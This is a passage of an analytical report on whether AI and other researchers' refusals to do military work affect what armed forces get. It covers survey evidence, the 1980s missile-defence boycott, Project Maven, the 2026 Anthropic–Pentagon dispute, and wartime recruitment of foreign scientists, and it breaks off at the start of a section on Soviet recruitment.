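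### What people say and what they do

The survey answers so far measure stated willingness, meaning what researchers say they would do when no job is at stake. That includes answers to CSET's question about a hypothetical contract, although CSET describes it as a measure of behaviour, in contrast to RAND's questions about comfort. Revealed willingness, meaning what people do when offered a real job or contract, is much harder to observe. Petitions and resignations at AI companies are evidence only about the people who acted.

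Employment records are a limited guide to researchers' willingness to do defence work, because people who do not know about their employer's defence contracts have not agreed to them. Aiken and colleagues checked their respondents' employers against federal contract data and found that 63 per cent worked at a company that had held a Defense Department contract since 2015. But only 17 per cent of respondents said they always knew who was paying for their projects, and people at companies with contracts were no more favourable to military work than people elsewhere.

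Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, got closer to real choices by questioning people in the middle of a job search. They had 129 responses from computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Their main results come from the 90 who had graduated recently or were in their fourth year, and 80 of these answered the question on military use of their labour. Each possible answer named the jobs the person would turn down, which makes it more precise than a question about feelings:

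| Level of concern | Jobs the person would not apply for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47.5% |
| Slight | Teams that directly supply the military | 22.5% |
| Concern | Teams that may supply it even indirectly | 17.5% |
| Strong | Any company that supplies the military | 12.5% |

Abdalla and colleagues report that 30 per cent of the students were concerned (the bottom two rows combined) and 48 per cent were not. Other figures in the table are more useful to a ministry. Seven in eight of these students would apply to a company that sells to the military, but fewer than half would apply to the team that makes those sales. The second figure is not far from the 42 per cent who would work on the battlefield headset in the CSET survey, but the groups are so small that the similarity may be due to chance.

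In the same group, 70 per cent had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. When someone had applied to a company with a record on an issue that concerned them, the survey showed them examples and asked whether they had known. Only 12 people had such a conflict over military work, and six of them had not known. Across all five issues in the survey, which included privacy and working conditions, 55 per cent of those with a conflict said the information made them less likely to apply.

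Some of the gap between what students said and what they did came from ignorance, and some was a choice. Students who did not withdraw their applications mentioned prestige and salary, or said that every large company does something objectionable or that somebody else would take the job. One wrote that their application depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me". Many did not contradict themselves by applying to Google, because students with slight concerns had promised only to avoid certain teams. Applying also did not mean that a student would accept an offer, and one said that a company's cloud services for the military would not stop them from applying but would count when they decided on an offer.

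The students ranked ethical concerns last of the six job considerations listed. On a scale from 1 (most important) to 7 (least), ethics averaged 5.01 and pay 2.31. This fits the general picture of people who compromise, but a ranking cannot show how many would refuse a particular kind of work whatever the salary.

These results are a limited guide to the people a defence ministry most wants. Many of the students, especially the Canadians, described a desperate job market. A leading AI researcher with several offers gives up much less by turning one down, so refusal may be more common at the top of the profession than among new graduates. Age may also matter. Abdalla and colleagues note that military uses were at least as prominent a concern as privacy in an earlier study of working software engineers, but ranked near the bottom among their own students. They suspect that teaching is part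 of the reason, since a review of computing ethics courses found none that covered military applications.

The gender mix of the respondents has the opposite effect. Of the men, 58 per cent had no concern about military use, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Men made up about 60 per cent of the main group, but 81 per cent of the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. Weighting the students to match the researchers' gender mix would lower the share with strong concern from 12.5 to about 9 per cent. This adjustment is fragile because only three men and seven others were strongly concerned.

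The students also underestimated how many of their peers shared their concern. While 30 per cent were concerned about military use, they guessed that only 17 per cent of people in their field would be. Objectors who think few colleagues agree have less reason to speak up, so the number of complaints inside a company may understate how many employees would rather not do the work. Managers could therefore face more reluctance than they expect, and reluctant employees could take longer to find one another.

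### The people who did not answer

Most people ignored these surveys. If those who objected to defence work were less likely to reply than everyone else, the results understate refusal, and if they were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate it. The size of the error follows from a short formula:

true share of objectors = s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

Here s is the share of replies that came from objectors, and k is the objectors' response rate divided by everyone else's. The table applies the formula to the main results, assuming objectors were half as likely (k = 0.5) or twice as likely (k = 2) to reply as everyone else.

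| Survey and objection | Response rate | Share in the survey | If objectors were half as likely to reply | If they were twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues: negative about Defense Department projects | 4% | 24% | 39% | 14% |
| Aiken and colleagues: not willing to work on the US battlefield headset | 4% | 58% | 73% | 41% |
| RAND, as in ExecutiveGov: uncomfortable with lethal uses, three software companies | 1.1% | 33% | 50% | 20% |
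| Zhang and colleagues: strongly opposed to work on lethal autonomous weapons | 17% | 58% | 73% | 41% |
| Abdalla and colleagues: would avoid any company that supplies the military | Open invitation | 12.5% | 22% | 7% |

A twofold difference in response rates is not extreme when 96 or 99 people in 100 do not respond. If objectors were only a quarter as likely as others to answer the CSET survey, the true share with a negative view would be about 56 per cent, and the survey's main conclusion would be wrong. The RAND response rate is also somewhat uncertain because it comes from CSET's comparison, which gives the wrong response rate for CSET's own survey.

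There is a little evidence on the direction of these errors. To test whether the topic put people off, Aiken and colleagues sent some invitations that did not mention defence or security, and the response rate hardly changed. But each trial round went to 300 people and brought in perhaps ten replies, so the test could have detected only a very large effect. The few people who explained why they declined gave various reasons, such as having no time or no opinion on the subject.

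The survey's respondents also trusted the government more than Americans in general did, and those who trusted it more were more positive about military work. If they were also more trusting than other AI professionals, the survey overstates willingness. Surveys that attract campaigners tend to collect strong opinions, but this one had few people at either extreme and a large neutral group, so activists on either side do not seem to have answered in large numbers.

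The Pentagon's AI centre and its Office of Net Assessment, an internal think tank, paid for RAND's survey, according to *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, a U.S. Department of Defense filing that sought permission to run it. Engineers who distrust the military may have been wary of taking part. But the template for RAND's reminder email gave the survey's title as "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in National Security", which could just as easily have attracted people with ethical complaints.

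Abdalla and colleagues tried to avoid the difficulty by telling students that the survey was about their job search and raising ethical issues only after asking where they had applied. This should have kept the subject of military work from affecting who took part, but it could not remove every bias. They recruited through professors, university departments and the discussion site Reddit, and they note that people who fill in surveys without payment are often more socially engaged than those who don't.

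For anyone interested in the most capable models, the choice of whom to survey may be a bigger problem than non-response, because none of these teams built its sample around the frontier laboratories. Aiken and colleagues found that concerns about the Defense Department had influenced some respondents' decisions about where to work, so objectors are probably not spread evenly between employers. A laboratory with a public policy against certain military uses has probably attracted more of them than one that sells to the Pentagon without conditions, so an average for the whole profession would be wrong for both.

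## Have refusals by researchers ever changed what a military gets?

Refusals by researchers have changed what militaries get, though usually less than the refusers hoped. In four well-known American cases, the armed forces lost at most some time, a preferred supplier or some support in Congress, and no refusal clearly stopped a programme. The losses were largest when a whole company refused. Researchers who lacked their employer's backing had the most effect when they changed the employer's mind.

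Three questions help compare the cases: what the refusers withheld, who did the work instead, and how much time or quality the military lost. The answer to the last is always the weakest, because armed forces seldom publish how late or how poor a replacement was, and the protesters and officials who comment have motives to exaggerate the loss and to play it down, respectively.

### The missile-defence boycott of 1985 and 1986

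In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to devise a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. His administration created the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, and in 1984 the programme opened an office to bring universities and small firms into the research. The office's director, James Ionson, expected no shortage of applicants. "People go where the bucks are," he said, according to *Science and the Military*, a 1988 special issue of the activist magazine *Science for the People*. The office received about 3,000 inquiries in the spring of 1985 and told potential researchers that the response had been "immediate and overwhelming".

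Some physicists resented being counted as supporters. That summer Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student at Cornell, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher there, began collecting signatures from people who would refuse SDI money. John Kogut and Michael Weissman ran a similar petition at the University of Illinois, and the two drives merged. The signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the American Physical Society (APS).

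By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed the pledge, Physics Today reported. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* gives totals for May 1986 of 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments. By October the organisers claimed nearly 7,000 signatories, including almost 60 per cent of the combined physics faculties of 20 top-ranked universities (The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*). The activist magazine later counted more than 12,000 worldwide, over 3,000 of them in Japan.

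These are large numbers for a profession of that size, but they overstate what the programme lost. A theorist who had never considered applying for missile-defence money gave up nothing by signing. At Cornell, the people most likely to take part worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, and the head of electrical engineering thought a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in contracts. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's chief, replied to the petitions that only a small percentage of technical people had signed and that very little of the research was basic anyway.

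The programme also needed only some of the people available. Even in the Illinois physics department, 20 people had not signed, probably more than the office wanted from one department. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a $1,000-a-day advisory panel for the programme in 1985, argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew that the shield couldn't be trusted refused to work on it. That is true, but nearly everyone would have to refuse, and a boycott by 60 per cent leaves plenty of people to hire.

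In constant 1982 dollars, SDI funding to universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, while the boycott pledge was spreading, then fell to $101 million in 1987, still about four times the 1985 level. The boycott may have contributed to the fall, as may growing opposition to the programme in Congress, but their effects can't be separated using the totals alone.

The boycott's effect on quality is harder to judge. When many of the best-known physicists refused, Ionson said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one." Science for the People presents this as an admission of failure, because he had been ordered to recruit the most brilliant people in the country. He may well have been right about routine measurements and wrong about inventions. But in 1987 an American Physical Society study concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive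 research just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defence. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, and the technical obstacles are enough to explain that without the boycott.

In October 1987 a spokesman for the programme said the pledge had had "absolutely no impact". Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, had said in late 1985 that there were "only a few diehards left" in opposition, but a year later he said he was disappointed and that the signature campaign was having a lot of impact. He was referring to support for the programme, and said he would have liked to have many of the signatories in favour of it.

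The organisers mainly wanted to influence Congress. Their pledge said that researchers who took the money would lend their university's name to the programme when it needed more support there, and Kogut hoped to slow the programme's growth long enough for Congress to reconsider. Congress did try to cut $2 billion from the administration's 1988 request of $5.7 billion, but a congressional aide who worked on the issue could not determine how much the boycott had contributed. Critics in Congress could also cite technical studies and a letter of concern from 2,100 scientists and engineers at government and industrial laboratories.

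That letter's organisers, unlike those behind the university pledge, did not ask anyone to refuse the work, because laboratory staff have little control over who pays for it, and for some of them refusing would have meant resigning. Professors could turn down one source of money and keep their jobs. Researchers at AI companies today are mostly in the same position as the laboratory staff.

Most physicists did not share the pledge signers' objection to the research itself either. A polling firm interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme. The members opposed deploying such a system by 62 to 23 per cent, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21.

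Science for the People cites an older precedent, the 1957 declaration by 18 West German scientists that they would take no part in making atomic weapons. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make such weapons on its territory, so Science for the People goes too far in crediting the scientists with stopping a government bomb project.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to find and analyse objects in drone video to help choose targets. In 2018 Google employees discovered that their company was working on it. About 4,000 signed an internal petition and at least 12 resigned, according to *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* (The Next Web). Google then published principles that ruled out work on weapons, and it let the contract expire in March 2019.

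The staff themselves withheld very little labour, since 12 people are a tiny part of Google. Their petition mattered because it persuaded the company to withhold its engineers and software. Google gave up little by agreeing, because the contract was worth only a few million dollars.

Other companies replaced Google, though accounts differ about which. The Next Web names Palantir, while Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, names Amazon and Microsoft. Both may be right, since several contractors could have divided the work. The Pentagon had time to find replacements because Google served out the contract.

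Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that the withdrawal set back the Pentagon's development of military AI, but does not specify by how long or in what way. It is also unclear whether the successors' software was worse than Google's would have been. The programme survived and grew. Palantir's Maven Smart System is now a core military system with funding for several years, and it does far more than label objects in video. The employees got what they asked of Google, but they did not keep AI out of targeting.

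The refusal affected Google for longer than it affected the Pentagon. The company became wary of defence projects in general, so the military may have missed out on bids that Google would otherwise have made. Contract records would not show that loss. Google's wariness faded in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of the $9 billion cloud contract already described, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed from its principles the pledge not to work on weapons, or on surveillance that breaks international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by citing the global competition for leadership in AI. By the end of that year Google's Gemini was the first model on the Pentagon's AI portal.

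The promise staff won in 2018 lasted less than seven years and never covered general computing services. Employees had no vote on the change and no contract binding the company to its principles.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute began in January, when Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to drop both limits. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion.

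Bloomberg reported that the department backed this with threats to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would cut off its sales to the Pentagon's suppliers too. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

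Anthropic withheld permission for two uses of Claude but did not withdraw the model, and Amodei said the company was still willing to negotiate. The military then lost Claude for every other purpose because the department chose to exclude it. The government therefore caused some of the loss itself, so this case is a poor measure of how much a company can take away by refusing.

The two uses were probably worth little to the Pentagon at the time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, wrote that no language model in its current form should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher similarly said that such models are too large and slow to run inside something like a drone. Surveillance is different, since AI can already combine scattered data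 about a person, and lawyers told Nolan that agencies can legally buy such data from brokers.

The department argued that commercial companies should not dictate how the armed forces use their tools in war or in preparing for it. This argument has some force, because a restriction that seems harmless in February might block something urgent in an emergency, when officers can't easily renegotiate a contract. But the limits were explicit, and the department could have kept Claude for other work and bought a second model for anything Anthropic ruled out.

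OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, but moving the work took much longer. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, and that month the department's technology chief estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. That implies the department spent roughly half a year getting back to something like its previous position. The officials already quoted disagreed about how good the replacements were. The government was still interested in Anthropic's technology, and by August it was discussing work with the company on Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive settings.

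#### Where the court cases stand

The department used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so there are two cases, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, District Judge Rita Lin suspended one label in March and ruled in August that the government had acted unlawfully. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and her ruling was still in effect in late September.

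The other label, which stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, was challenged directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to pause it. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, they weighed a contained financial harm to one company against judges managing how the department obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unsettled dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is open about enforcing its limits is not a supply chain risk under the law, ABC News reported.

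Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

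Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at an earlier hearing, Anthropic's side argued that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it. If that became the rule, any supplier that refused would lose only the contract. Under the September ruling, it can also lose customers who sell to the Pentagon, so its board has to weigh that risk before acting on its employees' objections.

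### The letters and resignations of 2026

While Anthropic was facing its deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the two companies' leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Nearly 900 people signed, about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI. A coalition of unions and activist groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft made a similar appeal.

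OpenAI's leaders made a deal at once. The company said its own red lines ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned and said those subjects had deserved more deliberation. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

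In March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading American company would harm the country's competitiveness. The brief did not involve refusing work, so its effect on the military depends on whether it helped persuade a judge. Anthropic has so far won in one court and lost in the other.

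In April, Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice-presidents, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google cannot see what happens on a network with no outside connection, so it could only be sure of avoiding harm by refusing the work. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number of signatories later grew to around 1,000. Over 100 DeepMind employees had also signed an internal letter against using the laboratory's work for weapons or autonomous targeting.

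Google signed anyway, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. The contract allows "any lawful purpose". It includes a statement that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google cannot veto particular uses and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. On 1 May the Pentagon announced its agreements with the eight companies already listed. If one had refused, the Pentagon would still have had the other seven, though some of the eight mainly sell chips or computing power.

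Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, put his case to Dean over lunch, and wrote to the chief executive. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, he writes that nobody at Google evaluated the framework. Turner resigned, as did Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher.

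Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the announcement, and resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google's cloud contract with Israel had already made her question her role. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently.

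The Pentagon did not use her grid software, so the immediate effect of her resignation was on a civilian project. A military customer would notice only if enough people left to slow the next version of Gemini, and a handful of departures from a laboratory that large almost certainly did not slow it.

Resignations over military work have been far rarer than the surveys would imply. Almost a third of the researchers asked in 2019 about lethal autonomous weapons said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation took up such work. At Google in 2018, 12 of 4,000 signatories resigned, or 0.3 per cent. In 2026, three of about 1,000 signatories are known to have resigned, also 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because others may have left quietly and neither contract was for a weapon that chooses its own targets. It does suggest that few people who object to military work resign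 over it, and that they were no more willing to in 2018 than they are now.

### Refusal by a person and refusal by a company

| Case | What the refusers withheld | Who did the work instead | What the military lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US academics, 1985–86 | Applications for missile-defence grants | Other academics, and laboratories already in the programme | No measured delay; perhaps some support in Congress |
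| Google, 2018–19 | Further work on Maven | Palantir, Amazon or Microsoft | Some time, of unknown length |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Permission for two uses of Claude | OpenAI, then other suppliers | About half a year of switching, and Claude itself |
| Google staff, 2026 | The labour of a few people who left | Colleagues at Google | Nothing visible |

A company's refusal disrupts a military more than one engineer's does, because the employer can assign another engineer, who can ask colleagues how the software works. When the company itself refuses, the military loses the product and everyone who understands it at the same time. It then has to approve another model for classified networks, reconnect its own systems and retrain its users.

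Even so, the Pentagon could do without Claude because ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available. A refusal by the only capable supplier would be far more serious, and so would a refusal by all of them, which was the aim of the "We Will Not Be Divided" letter. But each company gains business when a rival refuses, and OpenAI had taken that business within a week of the letter.

Individuals therefore influence what a military gets mainly by changing their company's decisions. The 4,000 Google employees of 2018 are the clearest success among these cases, and they succeeded because management gave way. Signatories of the 1980s pledge could refuse the work themselves, but their universities would not turn it down. Some opponents at Cornell wanted the university to ban the research but later backed off. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, believed they had realised that making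 research decisions depend on political and moral views would be an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent.

### Has staff leverage shrunk since 2018?

Refusals by researchers have changed what a military gets, judging by Google's experience. The company gave in to its employees in 2018 but overruled them in 2026, when they raised much the same objection.

The job market is part of the explanation. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened technology workers, and that companies hope AI may replace some engineers. A threat to resign carries less weight when the employer is already cutting staff. This applies more to ordinary software engineers than to the people who train frontier models, whom companies still compete to hire.

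Organising is also harder. According to Laura Nolan, Google responded to Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to the reporter said many staff did not know about the Pentagon deal because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one. A third of the people who signed the April letter asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation.

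The money at stake has changed even more. Suppose the Maven contract was worth $4 million, or $1,000 for each of the 4,000 signatories. That is far less than it costs to replace one engineer, so dropping the contract was an easy choice even if Google expected only a few more people to leave. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Google was worth up to $200 million, or $200,000 for each of the 1,000 people who signed in 2026. The classified contract is a separate deal and its value may differ, but the market beyond it is much larger. The Pentagon's budget for AI and autonomy was $13.4 billion in fiscal 2026, and for 2027 it requested $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group.

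Refusing now carries a penalty as well. In 2018 senior defence officials criticised Google, but they did not try to stop other companies from using its products. After what happened to Anthropic, Google's managers can tell staff that declining would endanger the rest of the business and that competitors have signed. The threat has a precedent from 1985, when Donald Hicks, a nominee for under secretary of defence, told senators he did not want department money going to outspoken opponents of its aims, even for basic research.

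Whether researchers can refuse also depends on the type of work. Google's engineers could decline to work on Maven because it required them to build something for the Pentagon. The developers of a general-purpose model such as Gemini have no separate project to refuse, and they will not learn what the model does on a classified network.

Pressure from staff and the public still seems to affect what companies put in their contracts. OpenAI faced more criticism than Google and has the stricter terms, at least on paper. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, which Google's lacks. But two contracts are a small sample, and OpenAI announced its red lines when it signed, before most of the backlash. Bullock also noted that OpenAI had published only a small part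 of its contract, so other clauses could undermine the guarantee. Outsiders also cannot check whether the Pentagon keeps to such terms on a classified network.

Recruitment is another possible source of leverage. If roughly one young computer scientist in eight would avoid any company that supplies the military, as the student survey suggests, a laboratory that does so loses those applicants even if no employee resigns or signs a letter. The loss would be greater if those applicants were unusually good, and the seniority of the April signatories suggests that some are. But this leverage is weaker now that most leading American laboratories have accepted the Pentagon's terms, because objectors have fewer other places to work, although Anthropic's refusal leaves them at least one. No public count exists of how many people have moved there, or turned down its rivals, for this reason.

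Anthropic's red lines may be the best evidence that researchers' opinions still count. The company drew them before any public staff revolt, and a laboratory that recruits people by promising caution would risk losing staff if it abandoned its promises under pressure. This is an inference from the company's position, since the court record covers the contract, not what employees told managers. If it is right, counting petitions and resignations misses much of researchers' leverage, because the employees with the most leverage never need to protest.

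Refusals by the engineers who adapt models for classified networks might still affect the military quickly. Google has agreed to change its safety filters when the government asks, and it needs engineers to make those changes. These engineers are few, need clearances and are hard to replace at short notice. Liguori, who worked on power grids, was not one of them. A dozen resignations from such a team could delay a deployment more than a thousand signatures from other employees would, but people who object to the work are the least likely to have joined the team.

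## What did states gain by recruiting or seizing foreign scientists?

A state that can't get enough of its own researchers to do defence work can look for them abroad. Judging by four large transfers since 1933, foreign scientists mainly saved time. They helped states develop a weapon or a field of research sooner, but in no case is it clear that the state would have gone without it otherwise. The gains lasted longest where the scientists stayed by choice and worked alongside local colleagues. Scientists taken by force were useful for a few years but contributed very little after that.

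Three of the four cases were talent transfers in the strict sense, meaning that a state organised an effort to bring in scientists trained or employed in another country. In the fourth, the United States did much less to organise the arrival of refugees from Nazi Germany, and often made it harder.

### The refugees and the atomic bomb

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. By 1944, over 133,000 German Jewish refugees had reached the United States, and a refugee agency counted about 2,400 academics among them.

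Émigrés including Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and they needed little persuading. Albert Einstein, also a refugee, had written to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn him about German uranium research and urge an American effort.

These émigrés were central to the theoretical work of the Manhattan Project but less so to the project as a whole, although historians often call them its core. Of the scientists who led the early university work on fission, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Harold Urey were American, and Enrico Fermi had left Fascist Italy. The United States also had the money and the factories, so it would very probably have built a bomb eventually without the émigrés. But the first bomb fell on Japan in August 1945, three months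 after Germany surrendered. If the work had taken even a year longer, the war might have ended before a bomb was ready.

The same openness to refugees also reduced the United States' lead. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, had fled Nazi Germany.

### Measuring what the refugees added

Nobody can compare the Manhattan Project with a version that had no émigrés, so the closest measurement of what émigré scientists contributed comes from chemistry. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) studies chemists because they usually patent their inventions, while the physicists' work was often classified and rarely patented.

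They began with all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 went on to work in the United States. They then looked up the whole group's American patents, which fell into 166 US patent technology classes. At least one patent belonged to an émigré to the United States in 60 of these classes, while the patents in the other 106 belonged only to German chemists who had not moved there. They counted the patents that American inventors received in each class between 1920 and 1970, leaving out the émigrés' own.

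| Technology classes | Patents per class per year before 1933 | After 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with an émigré's patent | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| 106 with patents only by other German chemists | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

If the 106 classes show what would have happened in the 60 without the émigrés, the émigrés' arrival added about 108 patents per class per year (138.0 − 30.2). After adjusting for other differences between the classes, such as their age and how many foreigners patented in them, Moser and colleagues estimated a gain of 75.4, or 31 per cent of the comparison classes' average of 240.9.

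Refugees may have gone into fields that were already booming in America, so Moser and colleagues used the classes in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them had reason to think about American prospects. With this method, they estimated the increase at 71 per cent. They suggest that refugees often ended up in the less promising fields, partly because of anti-Semitism. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

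Neither percentage is very certain. When the three economists allowed for each class's pre-1933 growth trend, many of the yearly effects were no longer distinguishable from zero, and they accept that the main estimates may be too high. The effect was small and uncertain in the 24 of 60 classes that had only one émigré patent. It was much larger in classes with two or more, as one would expect if the émigrés were the cause.

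How the effect worked matters more for defence than its exact size. The growth came from new people entering the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. American chemists already in those fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' collaborators also patented more, as did the collaborators of those collaborators. A few dozen professors can apparently redirect many more younger researchers, but slowly. The effect was greatest in the 1950s and early 1960s and lasted 20 to 30 years, according to a summary on the University of Warwick's *Importing Innovation* page.

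Newcomers do not always enlarge a field. When Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Cold War, American mathematicians working on the same topics published less, according to a study cited by Moser and colleagues. This was probably because journal space and other resources were fixed in the short run. Refugees probably add most when jobs and funding are also growing.

The 31 per cent rise in chemical patents is very weak evidence about work on weapons such as shells and explosives, because patents cover inventions that people hope to sell and secret work seldom produces them. The Manhattan Project may have gained far more than 31 per cent from its émigrés, or less. The study does support the general claim that a small number of expelled experts can change what a much larger country works on.

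Germany's loss also helped its rivals, since military strength is relative. Waldinger found in earlier studies that German departments that had dismissed scientists produced less research for a long time, mainly because the people they hired later were weaker.

### Paperclip and the Germans who went west

In 1945 the Americans, British, French and Soviets raced to collect German weapons experts, partly to use them and partly to keep them from one another. The American programme, which became known as Project Paperclip, was first meant to admit about 100 people. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip* (2007), Washington eventually approved about 700, plus families. The total usually quoted is more than 1,600 specialists, which probably covers a longer period.

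Nearly all the scientists sought had links to the Nazi Party or the German war effort, and some to war crimes. The best known was Wernher von Braun, whose team had developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Slave labourers assembled it in tunnels near Nordhausen, and thousands of them died. American officials objected to employing such people but then found ways around their own rules.

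The German rocket engineers were keen to work for the United States. They moved west ahead of the Red Army to surrender to the Americans, and one recalled ruling out Britain because "we do not believe the British can afford us." Large rockets had no commercial use, so engineers who wanted to build them needed military funding. Mick (2010) writes in *Serving Two Dictators* that most German scientists and engineers thought of their work as apolitical, which made it easy to change employers.

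Wernher von Braun's team of German rocket engineers began its work in America by firing captured V-2s in New Mexico, launching 64 of them starting in April 1946. In 1950 the Army moved the team to Alabama, where it developed the Redstone missile, with a range of 250 miles, and then the larger Jupiter. A rocket from that family launched the first American satellite in January 1958, and the team later produced the Saturn V that carried astronauts to the Moon.

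Recruiting von Braun was a smaller military gain for the United States than it looks. In 1955 the defence secretary gave the Air Force responsibility for intercontinental missiles, and its first, the Atlas, did not use V-2 technology as such. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the V-2 launches with giving confidence to the companies that built the Atlas and other missiles, and mentions contacts between German and American engineers that continued into the later Titan programme. The United States would almost certainly have had long-range nuclear missiles without von Braun, who contributed much more to the Army's shorter-range missiles and the space programme.

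One of the most valuable things the Americans took from Germany was knowledge of swept wings, which they could use without moving any Germans. On 10 May 1945 George Schairer, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, wrote home from a captured research centre that sweeping an aircraft's wings backwards let it fly closer to the speed of sound before the airflow over the wings caused trouble. He asked a colleague to tell Boeing's competitors. Boeing swept the wings of its B-47 bomber back by 35 degrees, and North American accepted a six-month delay to do the same to its new fighter.

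A letter was enough in this unusual case because American companies already knew how to design and build wings and lacked only the idea. The historian Douglas O'Reagan, who has studied the Allied search for German technology, says the Americans screened about three billion pages of German documents and kept finding that written reports fell short. Using German methods generally meant working with Germans for a sustained period. Oppenheimer made the same point in 1948, saying that information travels best if you "wrap it up in a person." According to CHSTM, a consortium of historians of science, the French seem to have grasped this sooner than the British and Americans did.

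### Osoaviakhim and the Germans who went east

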